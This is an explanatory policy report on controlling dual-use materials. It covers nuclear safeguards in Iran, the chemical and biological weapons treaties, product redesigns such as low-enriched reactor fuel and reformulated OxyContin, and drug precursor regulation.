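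The protocol helps the agency find hidden sites, but Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the new powers could not guarantee finding every one. If the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared activities, it may also relax its deadlines for detecting losses at declared sites. Lyman warns against neglecting material accounting in this way, because a declared plant is an obvious source of uranium for a hidden one.

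### Iran since June 2025

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and stopped sending early designs of new facilities, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuges. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

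The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile dates from the day the bombing began. According to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimated the rest. At 60 percent, the whole amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. That fits the warning by Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) repeats this warning and his remark that it does not mean Iran has a bomb.

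Nobody outside Iran can now say how much of that uranium survived or where all of it is. The agency believes that a significant amount is in tunnels at Isfahan, and satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that they had returned to many of the undamaged ones, but new American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 ended those visits. Since then they have inspected only the least worrying site on the list, the Russian-fuelled power reactor at Bushehr.

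The agency told its members in November 2026 that it was "increasingly concerned" about the declared plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never been inside the plant and do not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material, so its declaration has made little practical difference.

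Iran's stated reason is the danger of attack. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency talks on inspections could not go ahead amid "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, argues that the attacks have made safe access "materially impossible" and that treaty law allows a state to suspend an obligation it cannot perform. He points out that the agency withdrew its own inspectors for safety reasons. Iran's president has said that the country will accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

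According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle remains and that inspectors have long been ready to return. Iran's argument is strong for the weeks when bombs were falling, and fighting did resume during 2026. It is weaker as an explanation of why Iran has also withheld written reports on its uranium, or why it did not take up the agency's offer to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran. Iran may fear that such information would reach the governments that bombed it. It has complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Safeguards depend on a state disclosing where its nuclear material is, but a state that expects an attack has a reason to keep that secret.

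The board took 15 months to act on its finding. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council at several meetings, hoping for better cooperation. On 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against. Najafi objected that the agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram". That defence is weaker than it sounds because inspectors without access could not have detected a diversion.

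Declaring sites separates peaceful from military work only if inspectors can enter them and a secret plant is hard to build. Without inspections, a secret plant also becomes easier to build, because enriched uranium could be moved there unnoticed. A plant that started with Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium would need far fewer centrifuges than one that started with natural uranium, so it would be much easier to hide.

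## Can a treaty ban a purpose when the materials are the same?

Inspectors can check how enriched uranium is, but most poisons have no equivalent measure. The chlorine in a water treatment plant is the same substance that armies released over the trenches in 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans chemicals by purpose. The convention, whose inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

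The treaty permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as burning poisonous rocket fuel; and law enforcement. Police may therefore fire tear gas at rioters, but an army that fires the same gas at enemy soldiers breaks the treaty.

Law enforcement is the most loosely defined of the permitted purposes. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a drug related to fentanyl, which killed more than 120 hostages. The treaty does not mention such drugs by name, according to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* The treaty's members voted only in 2021 that spraying them is not a legitimate police method.

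In The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders emphasises that the treaty prohibits toxic chemicals by default. A poison invented tomorrow is already illegal as a weapon, which a list of banned substances could not achieve. But inspectors can't observe intent, so they rely on the requirement that types and quantities fit a permitted purpose. A laboratory could justify holding a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a tonne.

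### Lists, thresholds and visits

The negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide which firms must report and which plants inspectors visit. They sorted the chemicals by the danger they pose as weapons and by how much industry uses them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

| List | Example | Firms declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) | Minimum notice |
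|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any amount, except under 100 g for research or medicine | Any declared facility | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, a solvent | 1 tonne (less for some chemicals) | 10 tonnes (less for some chemicals) | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large commercial use | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
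| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes (30 for some compounds) | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Unlisted inorganic chemicals | Chlorine | Never | Never | None |

A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Even for these chemicals, members have relaxed a rule that hindered legitimate work. They must normally give 30 days' notice before sending any abroad, but they dropped the waiting period for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a natural poison.

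The UK government's 2016 guide *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, since updated, describes a plant inspection. A team of usually two to four inspectors arrives knowing little about the site. Managers brief them before they tour the plant and compare its records with its declaration. They may also take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. Government escorts help the firm protect its trade secrets. A visit to a Schedule 2 plant lasts at most 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and British plants of this type receive one every three or four years on average.

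Inspections are much less frequent for the plants at the bottom of the table. The treaty caps yearly visits to Schedule 3 and unlisted plants in any one country at three plus 5 percent of the declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight visits a year, and one with 1,000 can receive at most 20, or an average of one visit per site every 50 years. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, reports that the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024.

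The system also relies on governments to report accurately on their industries. According to the OPCW (2025), 88 countries declared relevant facilities or activities for 2023, 68 of them on time. In Britain, officials collect data from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Anyone there who wants to hold certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence.

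Chemical companies had reasons to accept these rules. Britain consulted its industry intensively before the treaty took effect, and American manufacturers helped shape the inspection procedures. The treaty also made it costly for a country to stay out, because since 2000 its members have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another.

### Thiodiglycol and chlorine

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes and also a precursor of mustard gas. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted a trader, Frans van Anraat, of complicity in war crimes for selling it to Saddam Hussein's government, which used the gas against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. The chemical is the same for both uses, so testing its composition can't show which one a buyer intends.

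Inspectors can tell what a material is being used for by checking quantities and customers. Suppose an ink maker uses 30 tonnes a year of a solvent that can also be used to make weapons. It must declare how much it used and for what type of product, and inspectors can compare its purchases and stocks with its output of ink. If the firm had secretly sold 10 tonnes to a weapons programme, its records would show a third less ink than expected. Honest firms spend some time on paperwork but can keep using the solvent.

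A firm that uses 900 kilograms a year falls below the threshold and declares nothing. The threshold makes sense for armies, which need many tonnes, but a terrorist group could do harm with far less. The general purpose criterion still covers such a group, but the police would have to find the group without help from the OPCW. Governments use comparable lists for drug ingredients, which traffickers need in much smaller amounts, and those lists have worked less well.

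Chlorine is much harder to control. Zanders puts world production at more than 55 million tonnes a year and considers any inspection system impossible at that volume. Even if inspectors could trace all but one part in a million, 55 tonnes a year would remain unaccounted for. He adds that none of the negotiators in the late 1980s and early 1990s expected anyone to choose chlorine as a weapon again.

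In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Syria had joined the treaty in 2013. The treaty's schedules did not restrict chlorine, but the general purpose criterion made the cylinders chemical weapons. Zanders writes that Russia, Syria's ally, has tended to stress the schedules over the purpose test. A definition limited to the schedules would have made the attack much harder to condemn under the treaty.

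The criterion therefore banned the use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria without blocking any legitimate use. It prevented no attack, but it gave investigators a basis for assigning blame. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights after investigators had blamed its air force for earlier attacks with sarin and chlorine. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* suggests national measures for unlisted chemicals like chlorine, such as reporting requirements, codes of practice and export controls.

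### Declared stockpiles and new nerve agents

The treaty's greatest achievement is the destruction of the weapons that governments declared. The total was 72,304 tonnes, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed its last munitions, 16 years after the treaty's original deadline. None of the treaty's 193 members has a declared stockpile left. Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

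This success is weak evidence that a purpose test can separate harmful uses from beneficial ones. Governments had declared these chemicals as weapons, and many were already inside shells and rockets, so nobody had to work out what they were for.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and the suspected poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026).

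The Novichoks were not on any schedule in 2018. The general purpose criterion already made them illegal as weapons, but routine checks could miss them because inspectors sample for listed chemicals. In November 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates, to Schedule 1, the first additions since the treaty began. They acted on two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after Salisbury.

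### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly the same purpose test. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. It has no inspectorate, and members only exchange information about their activities. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

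In the 1990s members began negotiating a binding protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

American drug makers opposed routine visits because they might expose confidential information. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe or its method of growing it, and an inspector could learn it by taking a sample or watching the process.

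Defence researchers had a related worry because the dangerous microbes they keep to develop vaccines and detectors can make their laboratories look like the early stages of a weapons programme. Opening these laboratories to visitors could reassure other countries, but it could also show an enemy which diseases a country cannot treat.

Richer supplier countries and many importing countries disagreed about export controls. The treaty promises members access to biology for peaceful purposes, but suppliers refuse some sales for fear of helping a weapons programme. Importers such as Iran wanted a way to challenge refusals, while suppliers insisted on deciding for themselves. Without a protocol, each state still interprets the promise in its own way, according to *BWC Article X* (2025).

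American officials argued that the protocol would miss determined cheats while exposing honest companies and defence laboratories. They had a point, because quantities are less informative in biology than in chemistry. Someone can keep a tiny culture and grow more later, so a limit like the one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol would give little warning. A positive sample is also harder to interpret. Sarin at an ink factory would be close to proof of a violation, but the anthrax bacterium lives in soil and is kept in legitimate veterinary laboratories. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, whom Daley cites, class biotechnology as deeply integrated into civilian industry, with military uses that are hard to distinguish from civilian ones.

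Because the protocol was rejected, the treaty had no inspectors who could examine Russia's 2022 accusation of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine. Arms Control Today (2024) lists the accusation among the events that brought members back to discussing verification. In 2022, members also set up a working group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, including possible binding measures.

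By the end of its August 2026 session, the group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The treaty is further from having inspectors than that figure suggests. The main new bodies in the draft would advise on science and promote cooperation. For verification, the draft proposes another working group, and delegates were still arguing over whether anything the new group discussed could be legally binding, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports. They also still disagreed about export refusals. The current group works by consensus, and no part of the text is final until members accept the whole.

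When the last session opened on 7 December 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, had warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Any result goes to a review conference in 2027.

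### Rule or inspectorate

The biological treaty's record is limited evidence that a purpose test can work by itself when harmful and beneficial uses share the same materials. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, notes that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. It probably did make such weapons less respectable, but many armies also considered germs slow and hard to control, and the Soviet programme shows that the treaty did little to restrain a government that wanted the weapons.

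Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby take the opposite view in CBW Magazine (2025), arguing that an effective biological treaty will need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemicals. The contrast between the two treaties supports them, though less clearly than it first appears, because the biological treaty lacks inspectors and also covers materials that are harder to inspect. Copying the chemical system would give investigators a way to test accusations like Russia's, but they would still have no quantity they could measure to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory.

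The control of thiodiglycol is the best evidence that a purpose test can prevent harm, and it depends on inspectors, cooperative firms and a meaningful quantity to measure. Chlorine has no such quantity, so the OPCW can act only after someone has used it as a weapon.

Even the chemical inspectors mostly visit sites that governments have declared. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" to look for a secret site anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government, no member has ever requested one, although the OPCW's director-general expressed great concern in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks.

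## Can civilian products be redesigned to resist harmful use?

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves a solvent such as thiodiglycol unchanged and relies on inspectors to check what firms do with it. Sometimes a manufacturer can change the product instead, if the feature that makes it dangerous is not the one that makes it useful. A research reactor, for example, needs neutrons, but it can produce them without weapon-grade uranium. If a redesign removes the dangerous feature and keeps the useful one, nobody has to ban the product, vet its buyers or guess at their intentions. AI developers try something similar when they leave hazardous material out of a model's training data.

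Governments and companies have tried to redesign reactor fuel, painkillers, fertiliser and satellite navigation to resist harmful use. Redesign has worked best for reactor fuel, although that work has taken more than forty years and is still unfinished.

### Reactor fuel

Research reactors outside the United States began using weapon-grade uranium largely because it was available. After the United States dropped its 20 percent limit on the enrichment of exported fuel in 1958, most existing reactors switched from low-enriched uranium (LEU) to highly enriched uranium (HEU). By 1978 the United States had exported almost 18 tons of HEU as research reactor fuel, according to Brown and Glaser. Some operators later said they had never considered another fuel. In 1978 the US government began a programme to reverse the switch, using fuel enriched to just under 20 percent.

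The difficulty was space. A reactor core needs a certain amount of uranium-235, and at lower enrichment far more uranium-238 comes with it. Since the core also needs about 20 percent more uranium-235 to compensate, going from 93 percent to 19.75 percent enrichment multiplies the total uranium in the core by

(93 ÷ 19.75) × 1.2 = 5.7.

A larger core would hold the extra uranium, but operators would have to rebuild the reactor, and the larger core would spread the neutrons more thinly. Engineers instead developed fuel that packs more uranium into the same volume. In the 1970s, reactor fuel typically held no more than about 1.7 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre. A uranium-silicon fuel that American regulators approved in 1988 holds 4.8 grams. Many reactors had been using weapon-grade fuel with well under 1 gram per cubic centimetre, and its high enrichment had only saved reactor builders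 from having to develop denser fuel. The new fuel could fit nearly six times as much uranium into these reactors' existing cores.

Conversion usually reduces a reactor's supply of neutrons, commonly by 5 to 15 percent, so some experiments take longer. Makers of medical isotopes irradiate small pieces of uranium to produce molybdenum-99, which decays into the most widely used radioactive substance in medicine. Patients lose nothing when these firms convert, because the isotope is the same whichever uranium it comes from, but the firms have to process more uranium and dispose of more waste for each dose. Some resisted converting for years, and in 2005 Congress relaxed the export rules for isotope makers in Canada and Europe. Congress later reversed that change, and the US government stopped exporting HEU for this purpose in 2022, once it judged that producers using LEU could meet demand.

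NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* reports that the programme has converted or confirmed as shut 104 research reactors and five isotope facilities. The agency has since converted a reactor at Kyoto University, which it counts as the 111th. These totals overstate how many reactors were converted because they include those that closed. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money*, written before March 2018, reported that 68 reactors and one isotope facility had been converted.

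The United States has also removed or disposed of more than seven tonnes of HEU and plutonium from civilian sites around the world. In June 2026 it finished clearing the HEU from an old research reactor in Venezuela, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA, EM team up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026). Much more HEU remains. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) put civilian stocks at slightly more than 60 tons and military stocks at 20 times as much. Because most HEU is military, converting civilian reactors does little to limit what nuclear-armed governments hold. Conversion is meant to keep bomb material out of places like university laboratories, where thieves might get at it, and the National Academies hoped that as a result only states might be able to build a bomb.

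Most of the reactors that are still difficult to convert are among the most powerful. Their compact cores already hold so much uranium that even the silicon fuel is not dense enough. Six of them, in the United States, need a uranium-molybdenum fuel with more than 15 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, which NNSA has been preparing to test in a series of irradiations. When Physics Today reported on the programme, the last of the six was due to convert in 2032, and high-performance reactors in Belgium and France were still using American HEU. The Department of Energy (2025) was still requesting money for conversions in its 2026 budget.

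Denser fuel can also be used to improve a reactor's performance instead of lowering its enrichment. In 2004 Germany started a reactor near Munich that combined dense fuel with weapon-grade uranium to get more neutrons from a small core, although the United States had pressed for an LEU design. Russia, which has more civilian HEU facilities than any other country, does not depend on American fuel and has had less reason to convert.

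Elsewhere, the programme succeeded largely because its sponsor also controlled the supply of HEU. A 1992 US law allowed HEU exports only to operators who agreed to switch fuels once a suitable one existed. The government could also offer to take back spent fuel, which operators would otherwise have to store and guard. In 1995 Paul Leventhal and Alan Kuperman, of the Nuclear Control Institute, described a further condition, universality: every reactor that could convert had to do so, and nobody would build new ones that used HEU. Operators accepted slightly worse performance because their competitors had to accept it too.

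### OxyContin

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, had no such control over the alternatives to its product. Each OxyContin pill contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which it releases over 12 hours. People who misused the drug broke down the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original and replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pill as directed could keep doing so at about the same price.

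Every state got the new pill at the same time, so a national comparison of deaths before and after 2010 would mix its effects with those of other drug policies. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, got round this by comparing states according to how common OxyContin misuse had been from 2004 to 2009. Survey data put it at 0.26 percent of people in Illinois and 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill changed behaviour, it should have done so most in states like Rhode Island. They estimated

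deaths per 100,000 = state effect + year effect + (δ × earlier misuse rate) + error,

where δ, which can differ from year to year, measures how many more deaths a state had for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse. For heroin deaths, δ was close to zero before the redesign and began to rise in the year after it.

Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent nationally between 2010 and 2014. But for each percentage point by which the redesign reduced misuse, heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 people. Alpert and colleagues calculate that the redesign could explain up to 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

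Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached a similar result from the timing. They used a statistical test to estimate when each national trend changed. The most likely date was the third quarter of 2010 for oxycodone shipments and September 2010, the month after the switch, for heroin deaths. Shipments of the seven other opioids that officials track showed no comparable fall.

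Evans and colleagues also sorted states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone use and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before 2010. Heroin deaths rose fastest where both had been high. In the other three groups, combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids grew more slowly after the redesign, so it may have saved some lives there. Nationally, they could not reject the hypothesis that a heroin death had replaced each prescription opioid death prevented. This does not prove that the replacement was one for one, but the contrast between the groups is good evidence that the redesign did worst where heroin was easy to get.

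Later researchers have disputed where OxyContin users went after the redesign. In *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, Zhang and Guth (2021) used newly released records of individual pill shipments and found that OxyContin made up only 3 percent of oxycodone pills sold from 2006 to 2012, or about 20 percent after adjusting for strength. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which remained as easy to misuse as before. They estimate that generic pills replaced 68 percent of the lost OxyContin sales in cities with high OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths later rose most where generic oxycodone had been common. After accounting for this, Zhang and Guth found that the redesign had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths. When they left generic oxycodone out of the calculation, they reproduced the earlier result.

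*Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* (Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues, 2024) lends this some support from West Virginia. Deaths from illicit opioids there followed the decline in all prescription opioid shipments, which began in 2011, more closely than they followed the redesign. But the redesign and the start of the decline were only a year apart, and West Virginia is a single state with an unusually severe opioid problem.

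Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the original comparison to 2017 and found worse results. A state with 0.23 percentage points more OxyContin misuse before the redesign, a typical difference between states, had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. They argue that former OxyContin users enlarged the illicit market, and that dealers met the demand with fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, which then spread into other drugs such as cocaine. Alpert had hoped, according to the American Economic Association, that the new pill would at least discourage people from starting, but Powell and Pacula found no sign of fewer new patients in addiction treatment.

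They also repeated their analysis using OxyContin shipments instead of the survey answers, and got broadly similar though less precise results. That resolves some doubts about the survey, but it does not settle how much of the damage came from generic pills. The two camps still agree that the redesign reduced misuse of OxyContin without reducing overdose deaths overall.

The Los Angeles Times' *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020) reports that advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, accepted that the redesigned OxyContin pill had reduced snorting and injecting, but saw no clear evidence of less abuse overall or fewer overdoses. The most common way to misuse OxyContin is to swallow it, which the redesign did nothing to prevent.

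Purdue's motives help explain why the redesign covered so little of the market. DiMario, Knight and colleagues examined more than 80 internal documents for *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (2026) and concluded that the company first pursued a tamper-resistant pill to protect its patents from a generic rival. After winning a lawsuit against that rival in 2006, Purdue slowed the work until 2009. A company with this motive does not want competitors to copy its safer design. Zhang and Guth note that until 2016 no other manufacturer sold an abuse-deterrent oxycodone pill.

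### Fertiliser and GPS

Ammonium nitrate is harder to redesign than a pill because the nitrate that feeds crops also makes the fertiliser useful to bomb-makers. In the 1970s the British government banned the sale of nearly pure ammonium nitrate in Northern Ireland, leaving farmers with a diluted version that contained about 27 percent nitrogen instead of 34. Farmers needed roughly a quarter more of it by weight. The Irish Republican Army learned to use it anyway and was still setting off very large fertiliser bombs in the 1990s.

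After a fertiliser bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, a panel of the US National Research Council looked for an additive that would make ammonium nitrate harmless. In 1998 it reported that nobody had found a practical one. Companies and laboratories have since offered less explosive blends, but governments have mostly restricted who can buy the fertiliser. The European Union, for example, bars the general public, but not farmers, from buying fertiliser high in ammonium nitrate. Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser altogether in 2010, but smugglers kept bringing it in from Pakistan.

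The designers of the Global Positioning System (GPS) faced the same difficulty, since the accuracy that guides a ship into harbour can also guide a missile. From 1990 the US military added errors to the civilian signal, which made positions inaccurate by up to about 100 metres. American forces with the right equipment could still use an accurate signal. But the military soon had to switch the errors off during the Gulf War, because it had too few of its own receivers and had given many troops civilian ones.

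Civilian users soon learned to correct the signal. Surveyors and shipping firms bought correction services, and in the 1990s the US Coast Guard began broadcasting free corrections along the coasts that reduced the error to less than 10 metres. The American government was then paying to correct errors it had introduced itself. President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, saying that the military could now deny the signal within a chosen region instead. The policy had reduced accuracy for hikers and drivers for a decade, although a hostile government with some technical skill could have corrected the signal as surveyors did.

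### Why substitutes matter

| Product | Cost to legitimate users | Who can reverse the change? | Unmodified alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel | New fuel and slightly fewer neutrons | A state with an enrichment plant | Few, mostly under government control |
| OxyContin | Small for most patients | Some users, with effort | Generic oxycodone, heroin and later fentanyl |
| Fertiliser | More weight for the same nitrogen | Skilled bomb-makers | Smuggled fertiliser and other explosives |
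| Civilian GPS | Large errors for everyone | Anyone with a correction service | Military receivers |

A design can place little burden on legitimate users and still fail, as the new OxyContin did. It failed mainly because people could abandon the product altogether. Some users defeated the design, but Alpert and colleagues note that doing so probably took too much effort for most.

Suppose a redesign stops 100 people from misusing a product, and a share *r* of them move to a substitute that is *h* times as harmful. Total harm falls only if

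*r* × *h* < 1.

A survey of OxyContin users in treatment, which Alpert and colleagues cite, gives a rough idea of *r*. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of those, or about 23 percent of the whole group, had chosen heroin. If heroin was a little more than four times as deadly as the original pill, that switch alone would have cancelled the redesign's benefit, even if everyone else had come to no further harm. People in treatment are not typical users, so the figure is only illustrative. The harm from the substitute can also grow after the redesign, as it did when dealers began mixing fentanyl into heroin.

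For reactor fuel, *r* is small. A thief who finds only LEU in a university reactor can't buy HEU from a dealer, and very few groups could build a plant to enrich the LEU further. The weak point is political, since a supplier can go back to providing HEU, as the United States did in 1958.

One remedy for substitution is to redesign every version of a product at once, as universality required of reactors. Abuse-deterrent pills made up only 2 percent of American opioid prescriptions in 2020, so the United States never came close to this. Canadian officials considered requiring all manufacturers to use the safer form of OxyContin. According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, the idea was disputed, partly because most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve snorting or injecting pills. A compulsory redesign would have removed the generic pills that Zhang and Guth think most users turned to, but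 it could not have changed heroin or fentanyl, whose makers are unregulated and, like other illicit drug makers, can replace restricted ingredients.

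## Why do drug makers find ways around controls on chemicals?

Controls on drug ingredients work much like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments list the chemicals, license the firms that handle them and watch for suspicious orders. Some of these controls have cut drug use sharply, but the effect has usually faded because drug makers rarely depend on one source or even one chemical. They can look for the same ingredient in a form the rules don't cover, buy it in another country, or start from a chemical that isn't listed yet.

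### Tables, notices and the pharmacy counter

The international rules come from Article 12 of the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking, which has two lists. Table I consists mostly of chemicals that end up in the drug, such as ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two decongestants that producers can turn into methamphetamine. Table II is mostly solvents and acids, such as acetone and hydrochloric acid. Governments must monitor trade in both, and many license the companies that make or sell them. Most of the older entries have large legal markets. Giommoni (2024), in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, notes that methyl ethyl ketone, which cocaine makers use, is also used to make plastics and medicines.

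An exporting government can notify the importing government of a planned shipment of a listed chemical. The importing government then checks the buyer and can object before the goods leave. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, has run an online system for these notices since 2006. In 2024 the system covered nearly 28,000 shipments, containing 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres of chemicals. Importing governments have not viewed 15 percent of all notices.

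In March 2025 the system helped to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. According to the United Nations, the convention had covered that chemical only since the previous December. The listing gave officials a reason to look at a shipment that would not have stood out by its size, since three tons is about one ten-thousandth of the tonnage notified in a year.

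National law governs retail sales. An American law that took effect in 2006 limits each buyer to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month, requires identification and keeps the product behind the counter, according to *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*. An adult who took the maximum dose on the label every day would use about 7 grams a month, so one person with a cold will never reach the limit, though someone buying for two allergy sufferers might.

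### One loophole after another

Congress took 17 years to reach that point, and each earlier rule left something out.

| In force | Newly covered | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder | Tablets |
| 1995 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Pseudoephedrine tablets and combined remedies |
| 1996–97 | Larger sales of those products | Blister packs |
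| 2001 | Sales above 9 grams, down from 24 | Blister packs |
| 2006 | All retail sales | Imports of the finished drug |

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that each federal rule before 2005 led producers to switch to whatever remained unregulated. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* describes one such switch in the mid-1990s. Once the Drug Enforcement Administration made ephedrine manufacturers report their buyers, illegal laboratories turned to pseudoephedrine tablets, whose makers kept no such records. One family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine in less than a year.

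The exemption for blister packs let people with colds keep buying medicine easily. But packaging doesn't change the ingredient chemically, so illicit drug makers could still extract it. Congress had limited the burden on legitimate buyers by accepting that some of the ingredient would be diverted to make drugs.

### The crash of 1995

In mid-1995, American authorities shut down two companies that had supplied perhaps half or more of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent. The study found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

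The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and drug arrests took longer, but were close to their old levels within 18 months.

James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu compared monthly hospital admissions before and after each regulation of the same period. Admissions in California fell 35 percent after the 1989 rule, 48 percent after the 1995 rule and 53 percent after the 1997 rule. The 1996 rule had no detectable effect, probably because it covered products that large producers hardly used. The 1995 rule took effect in August, within months of the two closures, so their estimates and those of Dobkin and Nicosia largely reflect the same collapse. Nobody can say with confidence how much of it the regulation caused.

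The 1989 result has a similar weakness. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) point out in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* that emergency visits involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana also fell steeply around then, as Colombia and the United States attacked the cocaine trade. Whatever reduced those visits may account for some or even most of the fall in methamphetamine cases.

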